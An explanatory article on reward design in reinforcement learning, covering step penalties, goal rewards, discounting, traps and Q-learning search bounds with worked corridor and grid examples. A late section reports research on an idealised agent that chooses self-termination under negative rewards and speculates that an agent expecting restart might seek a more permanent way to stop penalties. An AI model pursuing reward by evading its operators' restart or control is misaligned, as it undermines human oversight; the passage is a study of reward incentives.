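# Sparse and dense rewards in reinforcement learning, and what a penalty on every step makes an agent do

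## Episodes, returns and the main ways to reward reaching a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions to take. After each action the program receives a number, its reward, and over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to collect a larger total. Researchers use the method to train robots, game-playing programs and language models. A designer has to write the rule that produces the rewards, and when the task is to reach a goal, there are several obvious ways to do it. The designer can give a reward only on success, which is the standard example of a sparse reward. Rewarding signs of progress along the way, such as getting closer to the goal, makes the reward dense. The designer can also subtract the same small amount at every step until the program reaches the goal, so that taking longer lowers the total.

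These choices affect how fast the program learns. They can also change which behavior earns the most reward, since a program that loses a point per step loses fewer points by ending the episode sooner, whether or not it reaches the goal.

### A robot in a corridor

In a simple example, a robot starts in the first cell of a six-cell corridor, with a wall behind it. A charger stands in the sixth cell, five moves away. On each step the robot can go forward one cell, go back one cell or wait. If it tries to go back against the wall, it stays where it is.

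The agent is the program that makes the robot's decisions. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the environment as everything outside the agent, which here includes the corridor, the charger and even the robot's own wheels. The state is the agent's situation, here just the cell the robot occupies. The actions are the three moves. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "always go forward".

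An episode is one run of the task, from the first cell until the robot reaches the charger, which is a terminal state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) defines a terminal state as one that leads only back to itself, with a reward of zero each time. Ending the episode therefore gives the same total reward as receiving zero forever. This is worse than continuing the task if the agent expects the remaining rewards to add up to more than zero, and better if it expects them to add up to less.

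The return is the total reward over an episode. Designers often shrink later rewards with a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the first step, r₂ the reward on the second, and so on. With γ = 1 all rewards count equally, and with γ = 0 only the next reward counts. Murphy's two reasons for discounting are that it keeps the sum finite when a task might go on forever and that it favours reaching the goal sooner. One can also read γ as the probability that the interaction continues after each step, so γ = 0.9 amounts to assuming a one in ten chance of stopping at every step.

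Most experiments set a time limit, a number of steps after which the environment resets, but a reset need not end the episode. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained simulated and real robots to reach targets, and continued each episode through resets until the robot succeeded. In their worked example, the reward is −1 per step, the time limit is 100 steps and each reset subtracts another 20. A robot that times out three times and then reaches the target in 25 steps has a return of −385, whereas counting only the last attempt would give −25.

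### Four rewards for the same trip

Here are four ways to reward the robot.

- **Goal reward:** +1 on the step that reaches the charger, 0 on every other step.
- **Step penalty:** −1 on every step, including the last.
- **Both together:** −1 on every step, plus 10 on arrival.
- **Guiding reward:** after each step, minus the number of moves still separating the robot from the charger.

The first two have long been treated as alternatives. *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2000) called them the goal-reward representation and the action-penalty representation.

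On the short trip, the robot drives straight to the charger in 5 steps. On the long trip, it waits in the first cell for 5 steps and then makes the same drive, for a total of 10 steps.

| Reward | Return, 5-step trip | Return, 10-step trip |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward, no discounting | 1 | 1 |
| Goal reward, γ = 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Step penalty, no discounting | −5 | −10 |
| Both together, no discounting | 5 | 0 |
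| Guiding reward, no discounting | −10 | −35 |

Without discounting, the goal reward is the same for both trips, so the robot has no reason to hurry. Discounting multiplies the reward by 0.9 four times if it arrives on the fifth step (0.9⁴ = 0.656) and nine times if it arrives on the tenth (0.9⁹ = 0.387). Writers do not all count the same way, and Murphy himself, in an illustration with γ = 0.99, discounts a reward fifteen times for a trip of 15 steps. Counting that way gives 0.59 and 0.35 for the corridor, so the short trip would still earn more.

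With a step penalty, the longer trip has a lower return even without discounting, by one point for each extra step. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, use a variant that gives 0 instead of −1 for the step that reaches the goal. This would make the returns −4 and −9, leaving the difference at 5.

Adding 10 on arrival doesn't change that gap either, because both trips collect the 10. The same is true of adding 100, the figure in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where an agent learns to bring a sample to a target orientation for diffraction measurements. The size of the arrival bonus matters when comparing a trip that arrives with one that never does.

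Unlike the other three rewards, the guiding reward gives a return that depends on where the robot waits. The short trip earns −4 − 3 − 2 − 1 − 0 = −10, and each step spent waiting in the first cell adds −5, so the earlier 10-step trip has a return of −35. If the robot waits in the cell beside the charger instead, the trip still takes 10 steps, but its return is −15. Somebody who only wanted a charged robot would presumably not care where it waited. The returns differ because whoever designed the reward chose distance as the measure of progress.

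### Q-values

An agent usually has to choose one action at a time, so it needs a value for each action. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the learner's estimate of the return from taking that action there and acting well afterwards. For the robot in the first cell, with the goal reward and γ = 0.9, the correct Q-value is 0.66 for going forward and 0.59 for waiting, because waiting delays the arrival by one step. With the step penalty and no discounting, the values are −5 and −6. In both cases the agent can choose by taking the action with the higher Q-value, which is going forward.

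With the goal reward and no discounting, both values are 1, because a robot that waits now can still arrive later. Murphy works through a similar case, a strip of three cells with an exit at each end and a reward of 1 for leaving by the right one. At γ = 1, both directions have the same value for the agent in the middle cell. At γ = 0.9, the shortest path has the highest value. At γ = 0, only the final move into the goal has any value, so the values can't guide an agent that is further back.

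When γ = 1, a robot that breaks the tie by waiting faces the same tie on the next step. If it always waits, it never reaches the goal and its return is 0.

In Q-learning, a standard method, the learner starts with a guess for every Q-value, often zero. After each step it moves the estimate for the action it just took towards a target, which is the reward it received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. Information about the charger therefore has to spread along the corridor from the cells near the charger to those far from it.

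### Is a step penalty sparse or dense?

The literature is not consistent on this, and the disagreement can make two papers with similar rewards look as though they studied opposite things.

Murphy calls a reward sparse when it is zero for almost all states and actions. By this definition the goal reward is sparse, but the step penalty is not, because it is nonzero on every step before the end. Zhou and colleagues make the same distinction. They use "sparse" only for +1 at the goal and point out that −1 per step gives a signal on every transition, whether or not the agent ever reaches the goal.

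Vasan and colleagues instead call the step penalty "an extreme form of sparse reward" because its value never changes. An agent can tell a good episode from a bad one only by the total reward. *Autonomous Diffractometry* also classifies its reward of −1 per step and 100 at the target as sparse.

Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) formally define sparsity in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, where they complain that only a handful of the studies that attribute a task's difficulty to sparsity define it. They call the value that most transitions share the base reward, and define density as the fraction of transitions with a reward above the base. The corridor has 15 possible moves outside the charger (three actions in each of five cells), and one of them reaches it. The goal reward therefore has a density of 1/15, or about 0.07. The combined reward has the same density, with −1 as its base. Under the pure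 step penalty, no transition has a reward above −1, so the density is exactly 0. Molinghen and Lenaerts count a reward as sparse when its density is above zero and far below one, so the pure step penalty does not count as sparse.

Both camps are right because they describe different properties. One is frequency, or how often a non-zero reward arrives. The other is informativeness, or how much the reward on a step depends on whether that step was good. Q-learning in the corridor shows the difference. In this example, every estimate starts at zero, and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target.

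Under the goal reward, the target is 0 whether the robot waits in the first cell or moves forward, so its estimate stays at 0 either way. No estimate changes until the robot first reaches the charger by chance.

Under the step penalty, waiting has a target of −1, and its estimate drops to −0.5. The learner has therefore changed an estimate on the very first step, which is what Zhou and colleagues have in mind. But the first move forward has the same target, and its estimate drops by the same amount. After two penalties, the learner still has no evidence that one action is better than the other, which is what Vasan and colleagues have in mind.

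Under the guiding reward, waiting gives −5 and going forward gives −4, so after trying each action once, the learner has a reason to prefer going forward.

Rewards can be frequent but uninformative. In *Avalon* (2022), a benchmark of computer-generated worlds in which agents must find food to survive, the reward at each frame is the change in the agent's energy. The benchmark's description calls this "technically dense" but "effectively a sparse reward", because only eating produces a positive value. A fully dense reward, which assigns a separate value to every state, can also be uninformative. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) compared two such rewards. An optimisation procedure chose the values of the first to make learning fast. The second had an action gap near zero, meaning the best action was worth barely more than the next best, and Q-learning did much worse with it.

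Even a count that allows for the base reward is a poor guide to difficulty. Molinghen and Lenaerts built a small map with 101 transitions, 3 of which led to the goal, and then disabled up to four of the unrewarded ones, which raised the reward density from about 0.030 to 0.031. An agent moving at random reached the goal less often as the density rose, because the disabled transitions had been useful routes. The test shows that a task can get harder as its reward density rises, but the change in density was too small to show that density is irrelevant.

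Informativeness seems more useful than frequency for predicting how learning will go, so from here on "sparse" means a reward that rarely distinguishes one step from another. The step penalty is sparse in that sense, but its frequency still matters. Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that penalizing each action can make an otherwise intractable search for a goal tractable.

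### What is optimal, and how soon a learner finds it

Which behaviour a reward makes optimal and how soon a learner finds that behaviour are separate questions. They are easy to confuse because a failed training run looks much the same whether the reward made the wrong behaviour optimal or the learner was too slow to find the right one.

The first question can be answered before any learning takes place. The best policy can in principle be calculated from the rewards, the discount factor and the way the environment responds to actions, as in the table for two trips. The answer to the second also depends on the learning algorithm, its starting estimates, how it explores and where the time limit falls. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) makes nearly the same distinction in its list of properties a redesigned reward should have. One is invariance, which means that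 the policies that are optimal under the new reward should also be optimal under the original. Another is informativeness, which Devidze ties to the speed of learning. He notes that a reward for success alone is the easiest to write down, but that learning from it in a practical amount of time is often impossible.

A reward can slow learning without making the final policy worse. In *Autonomous Diffractometry*, agents with the constant penalty and the bonus at the target learned more slowly than agents whose reward also depended on the direction and size of each move. Over five runs of each, they performed equally well by the end of training. A reward can also be easy to learn from but lead to the wrong policy. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that receives extra reward for touching the ball. It may learn to touch the ball repeatedly instead of trying to win.

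Published comparisons of rewards sometimes change more than the reward. When Vasan and colleagues compared a step penalty with a guiding reward on a simulated arm, the step-penalty episodes ended when the arm reached the target, while the guiding-reward episodes always ran for 1,000 steps. They found that the step penalty led to slower learning but better final behaviour, though the reward alone may not explain the difference because the ending rule also changed.

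In the corridor, every row of the table except the first makes the same policy optimal, which is to drive straight to the charger. This depends on the charger being the only way to end the episode. If the wall behind the robot were replaced with an open staircase, one of the traps that Koenig and Liu considered for indoor robots, a fall would also end the episode, and those rows might no longer have the same optimal policy.

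## What theory says about the best policy when an agent can end or prolong the episode

When the open staircase replaces the wall, an agent that steps back from the first cell falls, and the episode ends. The designer hasn't set a special reward for falling, so the fall earns whatever the usual rule gives for one step.

| Reward, no discounting | Drive to the charger | Fall on the first step |
|---|---|---|
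| Goal reward | 1 | 0 |
| Step penalty | −5 | −1 |
| Both together | 5 | −1 |
| Guiding reward | −10 | −6 |

In the last figure, the staircase is one more cell, six moves from the charger. Under the step penalty and the guiding reward, the best policy is now to fall down the stairs. More training wouldn't help, because a perfect learner would do the same.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Take any rule for rewards and add the same number c to the reward on every step. If an episode lasts T steps, its return changes by

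c + γc + γ²c + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

Without discounting, the change is cT. In both cases it depends on how long the episode lasted and on nothing else the agent did.

If every episode has the same length, adding a constant c to the reward at each step changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The same holds for a discounted task that never ends, where every return changes by c/(1 − γ). But if the agent can influence the episode length T, a positive c rewards it for taking longer and a negative c penalizes it.

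In the original corridor, with the goal reward and γ = 0.9, the robot's 5-step trip had a return of 0.66 and its 10-step trip 0.39. Adding 1 to every reward raises these returns to 4.75 and 6.90, so the longer trip becomes the better one, and never arriving would be better still, with a return of 10. Subtracting 1 from every reward instead gives −3.44 and −6.13, which keeps the shorter trip ahead and widens the gap.

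Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the optimal policy, because it scales all returns in proportion. Adding a constant c to every reward can change it, because a terminal state gives zero reward by definition, so the total added depends on how long the episode lasts. If the terminal state also gave c forever, every policy's return would change by c/(1 − γ), and the optimal policy would stay the same. A designer who wants to guide the agent can use potential-based shaping, a form of extra reward that leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

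The same formula shows that a step penalty can affect which policy is best only if the agent can change how many steps are penalized. Suppose every episode lasts H steps whatever the robot does, and the robot loses a point on each step, even while it sits on the charger. Every policy then scores −H. With H = 100, a robot that drives straight to the charger scores −100, and so does one that never moves, so the reward carries no information about the task.

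Strictly, only the penalty has to stop, and the episode can continue. If the robot is no longer penalized once it is on the charger, it loses only 5 of a possible 100 points by driving straight there. Time limits complicate this in experiments, because a learning algorithm can treat a reset as the end of the penalty.

### A bonus for continuing, a bad exit and a late penalty

A per-step bonus is a natural choice when the agent has to stay upright or avoid a crash. It causes trouble when the agent is also supposed to finish something. Let the bonus be r on every step and let the goal pay G in place of the bonus on the final step. An agent that never finishes collects

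r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ)

With a bonus of r = 0.1 per step and γ = 0.99, collecting the bonus forever is worth r/(1 − γ) = 10. An agent next to the goal should finish only if the goal reward G is more than 10. The threshold is the same for an agent further away, since it collects the same bonuses on the way to the goal whether or not it then enters.

Suppose G is 5. Finishing now gives 5, while waiting one step and then finishing gives 0.1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.05. The agent faces the same choice on the next step, and waiting is again better. This incentive to prolong the episode is called survival bias.

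The threshold depends heavily on the discount factor γ. For the same bonus, the goal reward must exceed 1 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.999. Without discounting, no finite goal reward is enough. Raising γ to make the agent plan further ahead could therefore stop it from ever finishing a task that it finished before.

A step penalty pushes the other way, towards ending the episode, which is called termination bias. Imagine a goal worth +1 that is 30 steps away and a pit worth −1 that is 2 steps away. Both end the episode. With a penalty of c per step and no discounting, the returns are

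- goal: 1 − 30c
- pit: −1 − 2c

The pit gives the higher return when 28c > 2, so when the step penalty c is above 1/14, or about 0.071. At c = 0.05, the goal returns −0.5 and the pit −1.1, so the agent goes to the goal. At c = 0.1, the goal returns −2 and the pit −1.2, so the agent jumps into the pit.

The goal's return is negative at c = 0.05, but the best policy still reaches the goal because every alternative loses more. If there were also a neutral exit worth 0 one step from the start, taking it would beat going to the goal for any c above 1/29. Whether a penalty is safe therefore depends on every exit the agent can reach, including any the designer forgot about.

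A designer can make the agent choose the goal by reducing the penalty, raising the goal's reward or lowering the pit's reward. At c = 0.1, either a goal reward above 1.8 or a pit reward below −1.8 would be enough alone.

Discounting causes a different problem when the only penalty comes at the end of the episode. Suppose a designer wants a lost robot to stop and call for help, but gives a reward of −1 for the call because calls are a nuisance. There are no other rewards. With γ = 0.99, a call right away counts as −1, a call after 10 steps as −0.90 and a call after 100 steps as −0.37. If the robot never calls, it loses nothing, so the best policy is to wander forever.

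A step penalty would fix this. If each step of wandering brings a penalty of c, a robot that calls now gets −1 and one that calls a step later gets −c − 0.99, so calling now is better when c exceeds 0.01. The failure here came from leaving out a per-step reward, so such rewards aren't bad in themselves.

Combining a penalty of c per step with a reward of G at the goal is also sound in principle. If the goal is the only exit, the undiscounted return for reaching it in T steps is G − cT, so the fastest policy is best, and the return of a policy that never arrives falls without limit. In the pit example, the second exit caused the problem. On the staircase, the robot went to the charger when it received −1 per step and +10 on arrival, but went down the stairs when it received only the step penalty.

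### A grid with two exits

The standard illustration comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. A robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a grid four squares wide and three high. The top-right square is an exit worth +1, and the square just below it is an exit worth −1. A wall fills the second square of the middle row. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If the robot hits the wall or the edge, it stays where it is.

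Every square except the exits gives the same reward, R. Changing R changes the best policy, even though the exits keep their values. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, goes through five undiscounted cases, using the thresholds from the textbook's third edition.

| Reward per step, R | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Stay away from both exits forever |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Reach +1 without any risk of slipping into −1, however long it takes |
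| −0.04 | Keep to the safer side, but accept a small risk of slipping into −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1, even past the −1 exit |
| Below −1.6284 | In general, head for the nearest exit, even if it is −1 |

Between the ranges, the best policies are intermediate. Under the most cautious of these, a robot in the square between the wall and the −1 exit drives into the wall on purpose. This usually leaves it where it is, but it eventually slips up or down, with no risk of slipping into the exit behind it.

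A small change in the step penalty can change the best route. From the third square of the bottom row, the robot can reach +1 in three moves by passing the −1 exit, or in seven by going back around the left side. At R = −0.04, Gao calculates an expected future return of 0.651 for turning back and 0.632 for going up past the −1 exit, so the robot takes the seven-move route. Solving the same equations for other values of R shows that the robot switches to the three-move route when R falls below about −0.045.

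For the harshest step penalties, Gao notes that a robot right beside the −1 exit still does better to go round to +1. This holds for step rewards just below −1.6284, but solving the equations shows that below about −1.65 the robot does better to go straight into the −1 exit. The pit calculation gives a rough check on this figure. The +1 exit is worth 2 points more but takes one extra step to reach, so without slipping the switch would come at −2. Slipping makes the detour more than one step longer on average, so a smaller penalty is enough to cause the switch.

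In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman used this grid to test how often random rewards would make a chosen policy optimal. The policy heads for the goal while avoiding the −1 exit. They generated about 10 million reward functions, each with a separate random value between −1 and 1 for every state, and only about 5,000 (0.05%) made the policy optimal. This shows that the values for different states have to be set in relation to one another. It isn't an estimate of how often people get rewards wrong, since most designers wouldn't pick values at random.

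For this grid, their optimisation procedure gave −0.0223 per step, +0.6119 at the goal and −1 at the bad exit, another mix of positive and negative rewards that works. The step penalty is 0.036 times the goal reward, close to the usual 0.04.

### When finishing is guaranteed to be optimal

You can check every exit by hand in a grid of twelve squares, but for larger problems it helps to have general conditions under which the best policy is sure to finish. Operations researchers worked these out before most of the reinforcement learning literature existed. In 1962, Eaton and Zadeh studied how to intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time. *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 1991) extended the theory to tasks where some steps are penalized and others are rewarded.

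When the problem is stated in costs instead of rewards, a step penalty of −1 becomes a cost of 1, and the agent tries to minimize the undiscounted total. The task has one destination, which the agent never leaves once it arrives and where it incurs no further cost.

A policy is *proper* if it reaches the destination with probability one from every starting state. In the original corridor, always going forward is proper and always waiting is improper. Always going forward is still proper if the motor works only half the time, because the probability that it fails forever is zero.

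Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis make two main assumptions:

- At least one proper policy exists.
- Every improper policy has an infinite expected cost from at least one starting state.

They add a technical condition that always holds when the agent has a finite number of actions. Under these assumptions, they prove that some proper policy is optimal and that Bellman's equation has exactly one solution. In this equation, the value of a state is the best available sum of the immediate cost and the expected value of the next state. A planner can start from any guess, apply the equation repeatedly, and approach the right values.

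The second assumption is the one a reward designer is likely to break. When moves are predictable, it requires every loop that avoids the destination to lose points overall, though individual steps can still gain them. For example, the robot could lose 1 point per step and gain 1.5 whenever it enters the third cell from a neighbouring one. Going back and forth between the third and fourth cells would lose half a point per loop, so the robot would still do best to drive on to the charger. If entering the third cell earned 3 points instead, each loop would gain a point and the robot would do best never to leave.

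An undiscounted goal reward also breaks the assumption that never finishing has infinite cost, because an agent that waits forever has a total cost of zero. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis point out the same difficulty in optimal stopping problems, where the agent receives a cost or reward only when it stops. Never stopping is not optimal if stopping earns a reward, but its zero cost still violates the assumption, so their results no longer hold.

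In the corridor, the true value of every cell is 1, but a value of 2 for every cell also satisfies Bellman's equation. With those values, waiting appears to be worth 2, while entering the charger gives a reward of only 1. A planner that started with 2 everywhere would therefore never correct the values, and it might select waiting as the best action.

The theory has a single destination, so if a fall down the stairs ends the episode and the penalty, the bottom of the stairs counts as the destination just as the charger does. Going down the stairs is then a proper policy. The theorem guarantees that the agent will finish, but the designer has to make sure that finishing means success.

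### Traps, and what discounting does to them

A designer can instead leave the robot at the bottom of the stairs after a fall and penalize it on every step forever, so that the staircase becomes a trap rather than a way to end the episode. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, developed their 2000 analysis of such traps. They considered tasks where reaching the goal is the main objective and travel time is secondary.

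With a penalty on every step and no discounting, if some plan is certain to reach the goal, the plan with the highest expected reward is also certain to reach it. With discounting, neither a step penalty nor a reward for reaching the goal guarantees this.

Two routes show the difference. The safe route takes 40 steps and always reaches the charger. The risky route takes 5 steps, but one time in ten the robot falls on the first step and stays at the bottom of the stairs. The step penalty subtracts 1 point for every step, including those after a fall.

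| Reward | Safe route | Risky route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward, no discounting | 1 | 0.90 | Safe |
| Goal reward, γ = 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.86 | Risky |
| Step penalty, no discounting | −40 | −∞ | Safe |
| Step penalty, γ = 0.99 | −33.1 | −14.4 | Risky |

Without discounting, the fallen robot's losses are infinite, so even a small chance of falling makes a route worse than any safe alternative. With γ = 0.99, they total only 100 points. A one-in-ten chance of falling then lowers the expected return by 10 points, which is less than the robot gains by taking the short route.

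The two discounted rewards lead to the same route here because they rank all policies identically in this kind of task. The earlier formula gives a trip of T steps a discounted penalty of −(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which equals a fixed loss of 1/(1 − γ) plus a positive multiple of the discounted goal reward. A fallen robot gets the fixed loss and no goal reward, so the same expression covers it. In the example, the safe route becomes the best one under both rewards when γ rises above about 0.997.

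If γ is the probability that the episode continues, discounting adds a chance at each step that the episode ends and the penalties stop, even if the designer didn't specify one. Every policy is then proper, meaning that the episode eventually ends with probability 1, even if the policy leaves the agent lying at the bottom of the stairs. No policy can therefore have an infinite expected total penalty.

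Koenig and Liu also interpret discounting as making an agent optimistic about uncertain outcomes. Suppose one route always takes 20 steps, and another takes 10 or 30 with equal probability. Both average 20, so an agent with an undiscounted step penalty is indifferent between them. With the goal reward and γ = 0.9, the certain route is worth 0.14 and the gamble is worth 0.22. The gamble is worth more because arriving ten steps early raises the discounted reward by more than arriving ten steps late lowers it.

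*Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs*, by Koenig, Muise and Sanner, gives the algebra behind this. Discounting multiplies the goal reward by γ once per step, so the discounted reward is an exponential function of the total time. An agent that maximises the average of this value gives more weight to the best case than to the worst. A fall is equivalent to an infinitely long trip and has a value of zero, so the agent can accept some risk of falling in exchange for a better chance of arriving early.

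Koenig and Liu also describe the Selective State-Deletion Method, which removes the problem. A designer can use it with an ordinary planner to avoid traps without giving up discounting.

With an undiscounted step penalty, an agent would choose a detour of a million steps over a short route with a one in a billion chance of a permanent fall, which seems a poor plan for a robot with a limited battery. Koenig and colleagues discuss a lunar rover that has to reach a target before its energy runs out. The sensible objective there is the probability of arriving within the limit, which neither an ordinary discount nor a constant step penalty expresses.

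A worse difficulty arises when no route is certain to succeed. If every policy carries some chance of a permanent fall, every policy has an expected return of minus infinity, so a 1% risk scores the same as a 99% risk under the step penalty. In *GUBS*, Freire and Delgado describe an existing approach to this case that compares policies first by their probability of reaching the goal and then by their expected cost. An undiscounted goal reward handles the first comparison, because its expected return is the chance of reaching the goal, but it doesn't account for how long the trip takes.

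Koenig and colleagues observe that people often discount costs purely for mathematical convenience. But discounting can change which policy is best. In the example of the safe and risky routes, changing γ from 1 to 0.99 without changing the rewards makes the risky route the better choice, and the agent then has a one in ten chance of never reaching the charger.

### Shifting the rewards of an idealised agent

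The staircase robot could escape its penalty by ending the episode. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general version of this for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can learn any computable environment. No computer could carry out AIXI's calculations, but the model is useful for working out what a reward-maximising agent would do if computation were no obstacle.

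Martin and colleagues define death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations or rewards and takes no more actions. In AIXI's model of the world, the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of dying. If the probabilities add up to 0.95, the agent has a 5% chance of dying.

For an agent that maximizes expected reward, ending the episode is provably equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of zero. The rest of the analysis depends on assuming this zero, which the designer doesn't choose and which stays the same when the designer raises or lowers the other rewards.

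Two theorems follow for a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works:

- If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once, provided some other action has a value other than zero.
- If rewards are always negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

The proof is the same comparison with zero that applies to any terminal state.

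For example, an agent might expect 0.6 points on every step for as long as it survives. With γ = 0.9, survival is worth 6 and death is worth 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, shifting the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], survival is worth −4 and death is still worth 0, so the agent chooses to die. If the designer had also written an explicit death state that gives a reward of 0 on every step, and subtracted 1 there too, death would be worth −10 and the agent would stay alive.

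The result is what one would expect from the constant-shift formula, because death changes T and an added constant matters whenever the agent controls T. Martin and colleagues call it surprising because agents in the standard theory are indifferent to this sort of shift. The theorems leave out the common case in which some rewards are positive and others negative. The agent must then compare the total it expects from surviving with zero, as in the corridor, where a bonus of 10 at the charger was enough to keep the robot off the stairs.

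An agent that has to learn about its environment may behave differently. Each time AIXI survives a risk, it becomes more confident that there was no risk, because only its death would have been evidence of one. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate of the chance of dying on the path it follows falls towards zero, even if the real chance does not. It can still believe that other actions are deadly. For example, if it always walks away from a cliff, it never gathers evidence that jumping would be safe.

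They tentatively suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device. An agent with such rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it could, and its designers wouldn't have to specify in advance which capabilities were dangerous. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge. The device would also depend on the agent's reward being zero after death. An agent that expected its operators to restart it with the same negative rewards would gain much less by shutting itself down, and might look for a more permanent way to stop the penalties.

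## What theory says about how fast an agent finds the goal

An agent rewarded only at the goal may take a very long time to get its first reward, even when the reward function makes the right policy optimal.

### Six moves by hand

After each action, Q-learning updates one estimate:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × highest Q-value in s′)

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next state. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far the estimate moves towards its target. The earlier example used α = ½. When an action always has the same result, α = 1 works, and the estimate moves all the way to the target.

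A shorter version of the corridor has three cells: A, with the wall behind it, then B, then the charger. The robot can go forward or back, and backing into the wall leaves it in A. Every estimate starts at 0. The robot always takes the move with the higher estimate, and by bad luck it goes back whenever the two are tied. With a step penalty and no discounting, it makes the six moves below. The last column gives the updates that the same moves would produce under a goal reward with γ = 0.9.

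| Step | Cell | Move | New estimate, step penalty | New estimate, goal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | back | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | A | forward | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | B | back | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | A | back | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | A | forward | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | B | forward | −1 | 1 |

Under the step penalty, backing into the wall lowers that move's estimate to −1. Going forward is still at 0, so the robot tries it next. In B, the estimate for going back drops to −2, which is −1 for the move plus −1 for the best estimate in A. When the robot returns to B, it goes forward, the only move it hasn't tried there, and reaches the charger.

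Under the goal reward, every estimate is tied until the sixth move, so the robot would follow this sequence only by luck. A robot that always went back on a tie would stay in A forever. One that broke ties at random would need 6 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 4 with the step penalty. After the first success, the robot still has no reason to go forward from A, because its estimate for that move rises to 0.9 only after it happens to make the move again.

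### Where random search becomes exponential

The gap is small here because the corridor is short. If the charger is n moves away, an agent that chooses randomly between forward and back takes n(n + 1) steps on average to reach it. That is 110 steps when the charger is ten moves away and 420 when it is twenty, so doubling the distance roughly quadruples the time.

Now suppose that any wrong move sends the robot all the way back to the start, so it needs n correct moves in a row. Let Eₙ be the average time this takes with random choices. The robot first has to make n − 1 correct moves in a row, then try one more, and half the time that last move sends it back to the beginning:

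Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + ½Eₙ, so Eₙ = 2Eₙ₋₁ + 2 = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2

Reaching a goal that requires ten correct moves takes 2,046 steps on average, and reaching one that requires twenty takes 2,097,150. With the step penalty, a robot that follows the same rules as in the table, including making the wrong choice at every tie, reaches the ten-move goal on step 90.

Whitehead (1991) proved an exponential lower bound on the expected time Q-learning takes to find the goal when there is a goal reward and all estimates start at zero. He considered tasks in which the agent can undo every move and every state, except at the outer boundary, has the same proportions of moves that lead towards the goal, lead away from it or leave the distance unchanged. If more than half of the moves that change the distance lead away from the goal, the expected search time grows at least exponentially with the greatest possible distance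 from the goal.

A slight imbalance is enough to make the time to reach the goal grow exponentially with the greatest distance. If 55% of moves lead away from the goal, they outnumber moves towards it by a factor of 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. This factor is the base of the exponential, and raised to the power of 100 it comes to about 500 million. If exactly half the moves lead away, as in the plain corridor, the time grows only linearly with the greatest distance, provided the agent's starting distance stays fixed. The corridor formula has a square because the starting distance grows too.

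Whitehead thought that in many real tasks, a random action has less than a one-half chance of bringing the agent closer to the goal. For example, someone who fits engine parts together at random is much more likely to do something useless or harmful than to make progress. He concluded that trial and error alone doesn't scale well, and proposed adding an outside critic who rewards good actions and penalises bad ones. Even if the critic comments only occasionally, the search time grows at most linearly with the number of states.

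### The bounds for a step penalty

Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, replied that ordinary Q-learning could avoid the exponential search without a critic by changing either the rewards or the starting estimates. Whitehead's theorem still holds, but it covers only a goal reward combined with starting estimates of zero, so it does not support the full extent of his pessimism about trial and error.

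A companion paper by Koenig and Simmons, in *Exploration with and without a Map*, sets out the assumptions for the step penalty:

- The number of states, n, is finite, and the agent always knows which state it is in and whether it has reached a goal.
- Each action always leads from a given state to the same next state, and the environment doesn't change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps.
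- Every Q-value starts at 0, the learning rate is 1, and the agent always takes an action with the highest Q-value.

Under these conditions, the agent reaches a goal after at most on the order of n³ steps, regardless of the layout or how the agent breaks ties. In *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, Koenig (1997) shows that the same bound holds with discounting.

In the undiscounted case, the n³ bound comes from tracking a running total, which is the sum of all the Q-values minus the highest Q-value in the agent's current state. Each move to a different state lowers this total by exactly 1. In the table, for example, the Q-values add up to −5 after five steps, and the highest one in B is 0, so the total is −5. No Q-value can fall below minus the true number of moves to the goal, which is at most n. If no two actions in a state lead to the same place, there are fewer than n²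 Q-values. The total therefore cannot fall by more than about n³, so the agent must reach the goal within about n³ moves. Moves that leave the agent in the same state complicate the count, but the bound still grows as n³.

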